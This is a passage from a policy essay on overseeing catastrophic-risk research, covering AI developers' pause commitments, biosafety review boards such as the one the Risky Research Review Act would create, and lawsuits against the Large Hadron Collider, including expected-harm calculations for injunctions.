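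OpenAI has also started to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A licensing law might require approval at the same stages, but under the current process OpenAI chooses the standard, judges whether its own evidence meets it, and can change the process later.

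Companies may weaken such promises when keeping them becomes expensive. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause if they reached certain danger levels. Competition gives them a reason to do so. OpenAI says its new security measures took a lot of computing power and caused costly delays, which a less careful rival can avoid. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would ever do it voluntarily.

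SB 53 makes some of a large developer's promises legally binding but doesn't specify what they must contain. The developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework or for making materially false statements about its risks. But it may revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. A company that finds a promised pause too expensive could therefore remove the promise instead of pausing.

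A statutory pause would bind every company the law covers, including those that had not volunteered to pause. It would need a trigger that officials can check, such as a failed containment test or a specified hacking ability, and a rule for deciding when work may resume. Although a company can choose to stop because its engineers are uneasy, a regulator who orders it to stop will usually have to give reasons that would hold up on appeal.

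A compulsory pause could also discourage companies from looking for reasons to pause. An engineer who now runs an extra test out of curiosity might hesitate if a bad result would legally require the company to halt a billion-dollar project. Arnold and Llerena's minimum standards would help, because a company could not avoid the trigger by skipping the required tests. But no list of required tests will include every experiment a worried engineer might think of.

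## Who should decide, and how can an oversight body stay independent?

Licences, reviews and compulsory pauses depend on the people who decide when to apply them. Few people can judge research that might cause a catastrophe, and most of them do such research, fund it or work beside those who do. When critics asked in 1999 whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director picked the physicists who assessed the danger. The AI department that Sanders and Casar propose would face the same problem, because developers employ many of the leading experts.

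### Capture and excessive caution

An impartial reviewer would approve an experiment only if its benefit to society exceeded the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. A virologist who reviews her colleagues' proposals may gain from the results, and those colleagues may one day review her work, but she would bear only a tiny part of any harm. She will therefore tend to approve too many. Political scientists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the people it regulates. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because reviewers who trained in the same laboratories as the applicants may think the same risks are normal.

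An official with no stake in the research may make the opposite mistake. If the public blames her for accidents but never thanks her for a vaccine that a project made possible, B counts for almost nothing in her decision, and refusing is always safer for her career. Economists have long criticized drug regulators for this, because they face anger over harmful drugs they approved but seldom over useful ones they delayed. Fear of blame also gives the official more reason to worry about a small leak that would make the news than about extinction, which would leave nobody to blame her.

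Lawmakers who set up an oversight body have to make at least eight choices, and each can help against either error.

| Choice | To limit capture | To limit excessive caution |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Decisions that funders cannot ignore | Advice only, or a veto over a narrow class of experiments |
| Appointment | Someone other than the funding agency picks members | Fixed terms, so politicians cannot dismiss a member over one accident |
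| Membership | Outsiders, such as specialists in biosafety or ethics | Enough working scientists to recognise valuable research |
| Conflicts of interest | Members stay out of cases in which they have a stake | Past experience of risky research does not disqualify anyone |
| Budget | Money that does not pass through the funding agency | Enough staff to decide quickly |
| Public reporting | Published reasons for approvals | Published reasons for refusals and delays |
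| Time limits | No automatic approval when time runs out | A firm deadline |
| Appeal | Outsiders or dissenting members can challenge an approval | Applicants can challenge a refusal |

Some of these choices involve trade-offs. Binding power stops a funder from ignoring unwelcome advice, but it also gives others more reason to try to capture the body and makes its mistaken refusals more harmful. A funding agency can appoint reviewers who share its outlook, and a president can appoint loyalists. A strict conflict-of-interest rule may exclude everyone who has ever enhanced a virus, and those people know best how such experiments go wrong.

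Outsiders are not always the cautious ones. The mostly lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, let recombinant DNA research go ahead.

An oversight body's funding can compromise its independence. A body that gets its budget from the agency funding the research can hardly oppose that agency, and one that depends on applicants' fees has a reason to keep applicants happy. If the legislature pays directly, it can cut the budget of a body whose decisions it dislikes. Publishing the reasons for decisions helps outsiders notice errors, although some details must stay secret because they would help an attacker.

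What happens when the body misses a deadline matters more than the deadline itself. An understaffed body will let dangerous work through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and block useful work if it counts as refusal. Usually only applicants who were refused will appeal, so appeals correct mistaken refusals but not mistaken approvals.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the best-known American example of an oversight body that lacked independence because it had two jobs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to both encourage private nuclear power and regulate its safety. The AEC already ran the nuclear weapons programme. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC's regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would inhibit the industry's growth.

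During the 1960s, a growing number of critics called the Atomic Energy Commission's rules too weak on radiation limits, reactor safety, the siting of plants and environmental protection, according to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Commission*. In October 1974, President Ford signed a law that split the Commission. One new agency took over research and development and later became part of the Department of Energy, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety. Both new agencies started work on 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy survived efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

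The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the new regulator eventually faced the opposite complaint, that it was too cautious. In 2024, Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump accused it of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the downsides of doing so. Whether or not that is fair, an agency whose only job is safety gets little credit when a power station opens on time.

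NIH resembles the old Commission because it funds pathogen research and has also helped decide which projects are too dangerous. Its conflict of interest comes from having to question the safety of research it chose to fund. Unlike the Commission, NIH is not promoting a technology, and it can refuse a grant without harming an industry.

### The WHO smallpox committee

Only the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state centre in the Novosibirsk region, may keep live smallpox virus. In 1999, the WHO set up an advisory committee to oversee all research with the live virus. It also oversees safety inspections of both laboratories and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers.

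A scientific subcommittee examines individual proposals. According to the WHO's summary of the committee's 2014 meeting, every live-virus proposal the subcommittee had approved for 2013–14 was a request to extend earlier work. Bigger changes need approval from the WHO itself. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the committee wanted to let the two laboratories insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to help test drugs, and to let other laboratories handle fragments of up to 20% of the genome. Some researchers found at least two of the committee's recommendations controversial, and the WHO still had to decide on them.

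Most of the committee's members are scientists, and many have worked on viruses professionally. The WHO's membership page also lists a representative from each of the two laboratories, separately from the ordinary members. This appears to leave the committee open to capture, but it probably doesn't simply serve the laboratories, because in 2019 it judged that developing safer vaccines required no live virus beyond the studies already approved. The health campaigners at PHM, who want the remaining stocks destroyed, cite that judgement while complaining that the World Health Assembly keeps deferring destruction and authorising more research.

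The committee's job is unusually easy to define, since it covers only smallpox virus held at two known laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2016, a Canadian team told the committee that it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. The committee could discuss the experiment but had no authority over it. Even its authority over smallpox depends on American and Russian cooperation, because World Health Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

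### The biosecurity advisory board and bird flu

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has no power to stop research or publication. The health secretary appoints its members, and NIH runs its office. In 2011, the government asked it to review two papers describing how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The papers came from Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin, and NIH had funded both teams.

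In December 2011, the board unanimously advised the scientists and journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The board met again in late March and read revised versions. It then unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and supported Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within a few months.

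The board had some good reasons to reconsider. The revised papers were clearer about the dangers, and about the fact that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Members also heard new arguments that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. And officials had found no practical way to give the missing details only to people who needed them.

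Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, disagreed. In a letter to NIH that soon leaked, he argued that officials had designed the March agenda and speaker list to produce the result they got. Nothing public proves that they meant to, but NIH had paid for the experiments and also helped organise the meeting where the board judged them. It would have been better to let someone outside NIH choose the speakers and to include critics of publication among them.

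An even bigger weakness was that the board saw the papers only after the teams had made the viruses, so it could reduce the risk of misuse but not the risk of an accident during the experiments. Some of its later advice also went unheeded, including its 2016 call for oversight of privately funded work.

### Posner's review board and the Stanford proposal

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago, made a much stronger proposal in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He wanted Congress to require projects in certain dangerous fields, such as experiments at particle accelerators, to go before a federal board for assessing catastrophic risk. The board could forbid a project that posed an undue risk to human survival. He also wanted a national centre to study such risks, and lawyers with enough scientific training to question experts. Posner thought scientists were poor guardians in this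 area because their profession rewards them for advancing knowledge, not for protecting society from it.

Posner's analysis of the Brookhaven collider shows what the board's work might look like. He valued the loss of the human race at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure, and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year that the collider would cause it. The expected cost is then $60 million a year (600 trillion ÷ 10 million), enough to matter in deciding whether the collider was worth running. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, the expected cost would be only $60,000 a year. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that only physicists can estimate, so the board would still need their help. But the board could at least choose physicists from outside the project and pay some of them to look for mistakes.

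Three Stanford scholars, Megan Palmer, Francis Fukuyama and David Relman, made a similar case for biology in *Science* in 2015. *New approach needed for governance of risky research, scholars say* (Fyffe, 2015) describes their plan for a top-ranking official, such as a special assistant to the president, backed by a committee. The official would coordinate the management of biological risks, including the regulatory powers needed to hold people accountable. Fukuyama, a political scientist, believed the country had too much regulation in general, but he wanted a new regulator here because NIH's aims of promoting research and stopping dangerous research sometimes ran "at cross-purposes". Palmer wanted a broader group to assess the risks than the few technical experts who usually do.

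A presidential assistant could give orders that a distant committee could not, but would leave office with the president. A permanent agency would last longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) supports creating one, and criticizes the government for repeatedly waiting for an accident and then handing the problem to whichever office was convenient. A congressional commission on biotechnology unanimously recommended a consolidated body in 2025. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would require the White House to plan for consolidation, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

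### The Risky Research Review Act

The most detailed American proposal for a binding body is the *Risky Research Review Act* (S. 854), which Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced in March 2025. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency, and other agencies could not fund high-risk life sciences research without the board's approval.

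The president would appoint nine members to four-year terms, with a limit of two terms each. They would be an executive director who is a distinguished life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. Life scientists would hold six of the nine seats, so they could approve a project by majority vote even if every other member objected. The bill reserves no seat for an ethicist or a member of the public.

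Its rules against conflicts of interest mostly restrict ties to the government. Nobody could join the Board within three years of working for a federal agency. No more than four members at a time could have worked for certain bodies, including the Defense Department and NIH's infectious disease institute. Taking part in high-risk research would count as a potential conflict. The head of the Office of Government Ethics would review it, and the Board could then bar the member from certain decisions or remove her.

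The president could dismiss members only for reasons such as neglect of duty or incapacity. That protection may be weaker than it looks, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss similarly protected members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

An applicant for federal life sciences money would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the work was high-risk. The term covers research that could make certain dangerous pathogens more transmissible or virulent, and dual-use research involving those pathogens. The agency would have to check and certify the answer, even if it was no. If the answer was yes, the Board would decide by majority vote whether the agency could pay for the project, and would set minimum standards for containment, security and staff. It would consider 11 factors, including whether safer procedures could produce the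 same benefits. No single factor would be decisive, so the Board could approve research it believed threatened public health.

The Board could examine any proposal for federally funded life sciences research without waiting for an agency to refer it. It could also demand classified records, suspend funding for existing projects while it reviewed them, and audit old grants. The federal review body in the July 2026 policy, by contrast, only makes recommendations.

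The Board would have 120 days to decide, and an agency could not fund the research before then without approval. In a public health emergency or for a specific national security concern, the agency could fund the work temporarily if the Board had not answered a request for fast review within 15 days. An agency that disagreed with a decision could ask for a meeting, but the bill gives the applicant no appeal. A court could probably still review whether the Board had followed the law.

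Congress would authorise $30 million a year for the Board through 2035, which is about 0.07% of the $42.5 billion that federal agencies spent on life sciences research in 2020. The Board could hire up to 25 staff besides its members. Its budget would not pass through NIH, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The Board would also have to publish an annual report on its decisions, with a classified section for Congress. But the first report is due 360 days after the Board sets up a panel of outside experts, and the bill makes that panel optional. A Board that never created the panel could argue that it never owed a report.

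All of these powers depend on federal funding, so the Board could not forbid a company from doing the bird flu experiment with its own money. It would learn a little about private work, because an applicant that declared high-risk research would have to reveal who paid for all its active research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists oversight of privately funded research as a separate option for Congress.

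### The dispute over the Board

Supporters of the Risky Research Review Act argue that NIH has shown it cannot police its own grants. Morgan Griffith, who introduced the House version, cites NIH's funding of EcoHealth Alliance, which worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in a release from the Office of Senator Rand Paul, *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025). A statute would also remain in force after a president leaves office, whereas a later administration can quickly reverse an executive order, as Redfield and Moffit (2026) point out in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*. Paul told his committee that a permanent board judging individual projects would be better than an outright ban, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025).

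The most detailed criticism concerns a 2024 version of the bill with many of the same provisions. In *A Risky Review of Research*, Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024) welcomed the biosafety seat and the emergency procedure but thought the bill's faults outweighed them. They objected most to the Board's power to review research that nobody considers high-risk, which they said would put all federally funded life sciences under its control. They also feared that agencies would protect themselves by scrutinising every proposal or labelling ordinary work high-risk. Under S. 854, anyone who knowingly breaks the certification rules would face discipline and permanently lose their security clearance, which gives agency staff a reason to do so. Honest mistakes would not be treated as violations, which should reduce this concern somewhat.

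Koblentz and colleagues added the agency's 30 days of notice to the Board's 120 and estimated that a review could take 150 days. Under S. 854, however, both periods start when the agency notifies the Board, so the limit is 120 days. That is still slow compared with the 30 to 60 days the American Society for Microbiology requested in *ASM Comments on Risky Research Review Act* (2024). The society also asked for several biosafety and biosecurity professionals on the Board. After the sponsors revised the bill, *ASM Responds to Approval of Risky Research Review Act* (2024) called the new definitions a step in the right direction, but added that new rules would achieve little without money for ageing laboratories and trained staff.

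Critics also worry about political pressure on the Board. Two congressional committees could see any record the Board held, and the Board would have to answer any member of Congress within 30 days. These powers guard against the Board quietly serving researchers, but they also make it easier to punish Board members for an unpopular approval. Opening the records only after each decision would allow scrutiny with less pressure on pending cases.

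Under the 2025 text, recent participation in federally funded high-risk research would disqualify someone only from serving as executive director. The Board would handle other conflicts case by case, so critics overstate the conflict rules when they say the rules would exclude scientists who have done high-risk research. A stronger objection is that a strict Board could drive researchers toward private or foreign funders with less oversight, where the bill would give the Board no authority.

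The Senate's homeland security committee approved S. 854 by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025. Herrin reports in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* that the two opponents were the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar that September, and the legislation tracker Congress Docket recorded no later action. PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* shows the House version still in committee. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first. The 2024 version also cleared the committee but never reached the Senate floor.

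### The case for self-governance

Sundaram argues that safety does not have to come from an authority above science. Researchers make many decisions that no board will see, and their training and colleagues influence those decisions. She found that many community laboratories, where people do biology outside universities and companies, have a code of ethics, and that some interview prospective members or require people to work in groups. Outsiders have worried that lone amateurs could engineer pathogens in these laboratories. In 2020, a leading AI research conference began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work.

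Good habits can reach privately funded work and spread across borders without a treaty. Insiders may notice a danger years before a legislature can define it. But we cannot tell from the practices in community laboratories how many accidents they prevented, and people who join these laboratories may be unusually willing to follow rules. Sundaram also acknowledges that concerns about pathogen research have usually come from outside the field. A doctoral student with doubts may depend on the project's leader for money, equipment and a future job. Palmer warned that scientific self-governance could produce a "culture of invincibility over time".

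The bird flu dispute tested self-governance. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible, and they later extended it to about a year. No law required the pause, and it gave governments time to write new rules. However, it began only after Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had made their viruses and the public had become alarmed, and the researchers themselves decided when to end it.

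An oversight body needs some of the same goodwill, because it will often learn of a mistake only if somebody in the laboratory admits it. One way to encourage such admissions without giving up control is to separate reporting from punishment, as American aviation does. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report many of their own errors confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, while a separate agency can still ground them.

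## Can a court stop an experiment before it is run?

When officials cannot or will not stop a dangerous experiment, an outsider can ask a court for an injunction. Judges often issue such orders against violent spouses, or against employees who might take trade secrets to a rival. An order can come within days, and anyone who defies it risks prison for contempt. But someone who fears that an experiment will end the world has to convince a judge of a danger that has never occurred and that hardly anyone in the courtroom can assess. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked several courts to stop it and lost every time, and none of the courts held a trial on whether the machine was safe.

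### The lawsuits against the collider

The collider belongs to CERN, an organisation of European states with a laboratory on the Swiss-French border. Its physicists planned to send protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel and smash them together at record energies. Under some theories of gravity, the collisions could make microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any black hole to evaporate at once, but the critics feared one might survive and grow.

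On 21 March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. The defendants were CERN and the two American agencies that had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) records three disasters that Wagner and Sancho thought possible: the Earth might fall into a black hole, turn into a "strangelet" (a lump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself), or undergo a runaway reaction started by a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole).

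CERN was the obvious defendant, but its treaties with Switzerland and France, the obvious places to sue, give it immunity from legal process. Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that a Swiss claim filed in 2008 failed for this reason. The treaties do require CERN to offer arbitration or something similar for private disputes, but CERN would control the form of the arbitration, and Johnson found no opponent of the experiment who had asked for it.

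Another group, which included the German biochemist Otto Rössler, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the launch planned for 10 September 2008. The court refused in late August, in a short email that gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court still had to rule on whether the experiment violated the right to life.

In Hawaii, Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before taking them. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September, 16 days after the first beams had gone round the tunnel. The United States had no vote on CERN's council and had contributed $531 million, about 9% of the construction cost. Courts had earlier found 10% of a project's funding too little to make it a major federal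 action. Without a major federal action, the court had no jurisdiction. Gillmor accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. In 2023, Congress wrote a similar limit into NEPA by excluding projects with minimal federal funding.

Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case. A claimant in a US federal court must show a credible threat of an injury that the defendant's conduct causes and a ruling could remedy. The judges called Wagner's fear speculative. They added that the American agencies did not control the collider, so their failure to write an environmental study could not cause the Earth's destruction. An order against them would not have stopped CERN, which Wagner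 had never properly served with the claim. The decision does not bind later courts, but they must follow the Supreme Court ruling that set the test it applied.

A German woman living in Zurich avoided CERN's immunity by suing her own government. She wanted Germany to use its position in CERN to keep the collisions at energies that older machines had already reached. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), rejected her complaint on 18 February 2010, although its legal standard was more favourable to her than the American one. Under German constitutional law, the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and for a disaster of apocalyptic proportions, the current state of science must practically rule it out.

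Her complaint failed because she could not offer "a coherent account of how her fears would come about" (translated in The Independent's *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*). By her own account, some of her supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", had never been published or worked out even in outline. The court held that a claimant cannot just demand that the government disprove her warning, however large the disaster she predicts. Otherwise, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. The judges also left the government to weigh scientific disputes, provided it did so responsibly. They did not decide whether Germany must protect its citizens from an international organisation to which it belongs.

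### The arithmetic of a preliminary injunction

Suppose that a claimant finds a defendant within the court's reach and has standing. A full trial could take years, so she would ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the activity until the trial is over. The judge has to decide on incomplete evidence and could make either of two mistakes: refusing an order to a claimant who is right, or granting one to a claimant who is wrong. Richard Posner, the judge who proposed a federal review board for catastrophic risks, put this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a manufacturer and its distributor. The judge should grant the order if

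P × (harm of refusing) > (1 − P) × (harm of granting),

where P is the chance that the claimant is right.

P normally measures doubt about the law. Johnson gives the example of homeowners who object to an airport's longer opening hours. Everybody knows there will be more noise, and the question is whether the homeowners have a right to quiet. In the collider case, the doubt is about the facts. If we assume the law forbids destroying the Earth, P becomes the chance that the experiment would destroy it.

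Suppose the probability of disaster, P, is one in a million and a delay would cost $1 billion. The result then depends on the value placed on human survival. Posner's deliberately low figure of $600 trillion assumed $50,000 per life. Johnson prefers $5 million per life, which economists derived from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. For six billion people, that comes to $30 quadrillion. He also tries counting future generations, valuing each year of life at $129,000, over the five billion years until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

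| Value of human survival | Expected harm at one in a million | Chance of extinction that would justify a $1 billion delay |
|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion | $600 million | About 1 in 600,000 |
| $30 quadrillion | $30 billion | About 1 in 30 million |
| $3.87 septillion (3.87 × 10²⁴) | $3.87 quintillion | About 1 in 4 quadrillion |

Using Johnson's value for a life, the expected harm from a one-in-a-million risk is thirty times the cost of the delay and about five times the cost of building the collider. If future people count as well, the expected harm is tens of thousands of times the world's annual economic output, so the cost of delaying an experiment could never justify refusing the order.

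Johnson distrusts such calculations. Posner calculated that the Brookhaven collider would produce a net loss of $100 million. When Johnson raised the annual research benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, he got a net gain of $1.1 billion, and neither set of numbers was better founded. He also points out that American common law awards no damages for death itself, although statutes may compensate the relatives. A judge who applied the common-law rule literally would count no damages for the deaths in a quick extinction.

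The arithmetic also gives claimants a reason to exaggerate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection, known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, someone who describes a big enough disaster could have almost anything prohibited. The paper replies that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Such estimates would help a claimant with the formula, but she would still have to persuade a judge to believe them.

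In November 2008, the Supreme Court ruled out this approach in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a case about whales and the Navy's use of sonar. A claimant must show that she is likely to win at trial, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order would serve the public interest. The justices held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm, which the lower court had accepted, was not enough. The claimant must therefore show that harm is likely before the judge compares the two sides' losses, so a one-in-a-million danger is not enough, however large the loss.

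*Winter* protects researchers from far-fetched claims, but it leads to the wrong result for serious ones. A 1% chance of extinction is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, but almost nobody would think an experiment worth that risk. Justice Ginsburg noted in dissent that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the rest of a claim was very strong, and she did not believe the majority had ended that practice. Appeals courts have since generally required that the harm be likely.

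Johnson's best precedent is an older case from Kentucky. During the Second World War, a railway company asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto the track. The trial judge refused, since a landslide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing. In 1946, the appeals court reversed his decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". An opponent of the collider could use that language, but in the Kentucky case the trial judge had found some slippage probable, and everybody understood how a landslide could hit a train.

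### The chance that the safety analysis is wrong

CERN's defenders put the risk far below one in a million. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who co-wrote the main safety paper, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If that figure is right, the expected harm is a tiny fraction of a cent even at the highest valuation in the table.

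Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. Scientists who calculate a risk give the probability of disaster on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A),

where X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed. Suppose that a report estimates the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The reader should then believe in a risk about a thousand times higher than the report's.

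A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten of every thousand biomedical papers if all got the scrutiny that leading journals give. Physicists make mistakes too, even when lives depend on their work. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked how one form of lithium would react. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

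An analysis that helped to clear the Brookhaven collider also had a gap. It relied on cosmic rays, which are natural high-energy particles, having struck matter in space for billions of years without destroying the stars and planets we see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, a tighter limit than the original analysis gave.

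The gap was therefore real, but it didn't make the collider more dangerous. The weak point in applying the formula is the chance of disaster when a safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that chance is. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in their example falls to two in a billion.

For the Large Hadron Collider, they asked instead how confident the physicists would need to be. Suppose, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, the added risk from a flawed argument would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They saw no evidence to justify that much confidence and wanted further study before the collider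 ran. They also praised the latest safety paper for combining three arguments, so that a later one could still hold if an earlier one failed.

Critics replied that, by this reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. This answer works only if somebody has to describe a plausible mechanism before the formula applies, which is close to what the German court required. The formula would seldom be enough in an American court, because under *Winter* a plaintiff must show that harm is likely, and the formula can raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to only one in a million.

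### Judging the physicists instead of the physics

A judge who cannot follow the science would normally rely on expert witnesses. American courts screen their testimony partly by asking whether a theory can be tested and whether other scientists accept it. Neither question helps much here, because the decisive test is the experiment the claimant wants to stop, and she disputes the judgement of the scientific community whose acceptance would count.

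Johnson proposes that the judge assess how reliable the safety case is by looking at the people and the process behind it. The judge would consider four sources of error: defective theory, faulty work, credulity or neglect, and bias.

He found that the theory behind the assurances about black holes had changed quickly. In 1999, physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then relied on the expectation that the black holes would evaporate, until a respected theorist questioned this in 2004. By 2008, the safety argument depended partly on the survival of eight white dwarf stars, which dangerous black holes would already have destroyed. The observations of five of those stars came from a single paper, which raises the question of faulty work.

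A judge can also spot some errors without knowing any physics. Scientists reviewing the Brookhaven collider calculated, under one set of assumptions, that the chance of catastrophe was less than one in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin". After Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised their reasoning, they changed the limit to one in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

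To test for credulity and neglect, Johnson would look for groupthink and for scientists who keep quiet to protect their careers. His evidence here is thinner. He describes a talk at CERN where the physicist John Ellis asked anyone who thought the black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then reminded the audience that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this as a warning to dissenters, but it may have been only a joke. His evidence of possible bias is stronger. All five members of the 2008 safety panel were affiliated with CERN, and they relied on a paper that Mangano had written with a scientist who was about to take up a visiting post there. Johnson thinks a drug company that assessed its own product this way would face an enormous scandal.

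Courts are good at this kind of inquiry. They can compel witnesses to testify and hand over emails, and they routinely decide whether witnesses have a reason to slant their testimony. If the answers were worrying enough, Johnson would let a judge grant a preliminary injunction under a looser test, which requires "serious questions" and a balance of hardships that tips sharply towards the claimant. But the main decisions he cites for that test predate *Winter*. The Ninth Circuit still accepts serious questions about the merits, but it also requires the claimant to show that harm is likely.

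Johnson's factors would also count against almost any ambitious project. Frontier research relies on new theory, and the people who understand the research best are usually the ones doing it. A judge could find all four kinds of weakness and still not know whether the chance of disaster was one in a hundred or zero. Johnson did not decide whether the collider should be stopped, but wanted a judge to hear the evidence first.

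### Arvidsson's proposal

Arvidsson applies the same four categories, which he calls deficiency factors, to any review of research that might cause extinction. The reviewer would ask whether the existing risk assessment is as reliable as it should be now, without having to estimate the probability of disaster or choose between rival scientific theories. An assessment that fails today could pass later, once the theory has settled and other scientists have checked the work.

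If a court found the assessment deficient, the sensible response would be to pause the experiment while someone repairs the assessment, for example by bringing in outside reviewers or repeating the calculations independently. The finding would not automatically ban the experiment. A developer might also start at low power and increase it in steps. This approach avoids Johnson's problem of having to treat doubts about the reviewers as proof of danger.

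Arvidsson considers three bodies that could apply the test: the courts, a new international agency and an existing international organisation. Courts can already compel evidence, but treaty immunity would prevent most of them from exercising jurisdiction over CERN. States would have to agree to create a new agency, and an existing organisation would probably need new powers and expert staff. The thesis is mainly about the theory behind the test, so lawmakers would still have to decide how long a pause could last and who could demand one.

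Arvidsson also describes proposals to change the courts themselves. Peterson proposes a specialised science court. Villmer proposes a court for NEPA cases and would make preliminary injunctions mandatory whenever there was a reasonable belief that human life was at risk. Mandatory injunctions would remove the obstacle in *Winter*, but claimants would argue over what counts as a reasonable belief.

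### A sound experiment with a determined opponent

Suppose a university has built a collider that is in fact perfectly safe. A year's delay would cost $100 million. The university's own staff wrote the safety report, which puts the risk at one in a billion. An opponent sues and describes a new way the machine might destroy the Earth.

If human survival is valued at $30 quadrillion, Posner's formula favours an injunction when the risk exceeds about one in 300 million. The opponent can use the illustrative numbers from Ord and colleagues to argue that the true risk is one in a million, so she wins under this formula. She loses under *Winter*, but she has a fair chance under Johnson's test because the reviewers work for the university and the physics is new.

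Under Arvidsson's test, the reviewer would probably find the assessment deficient, and the university could respond by paying an outside team to analyse the risk by a different method. If each analysis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is one in a thousand, this adds one in a billion to the reported risk, for a total of two in a billion. The expected harm is now $60 million, less than the cost of a year's delay, so even Posner's formula no longer supports an injunction. In practice, the reduction in risk would be smaller, because teams learn from the same textbooks and may share a mistake.

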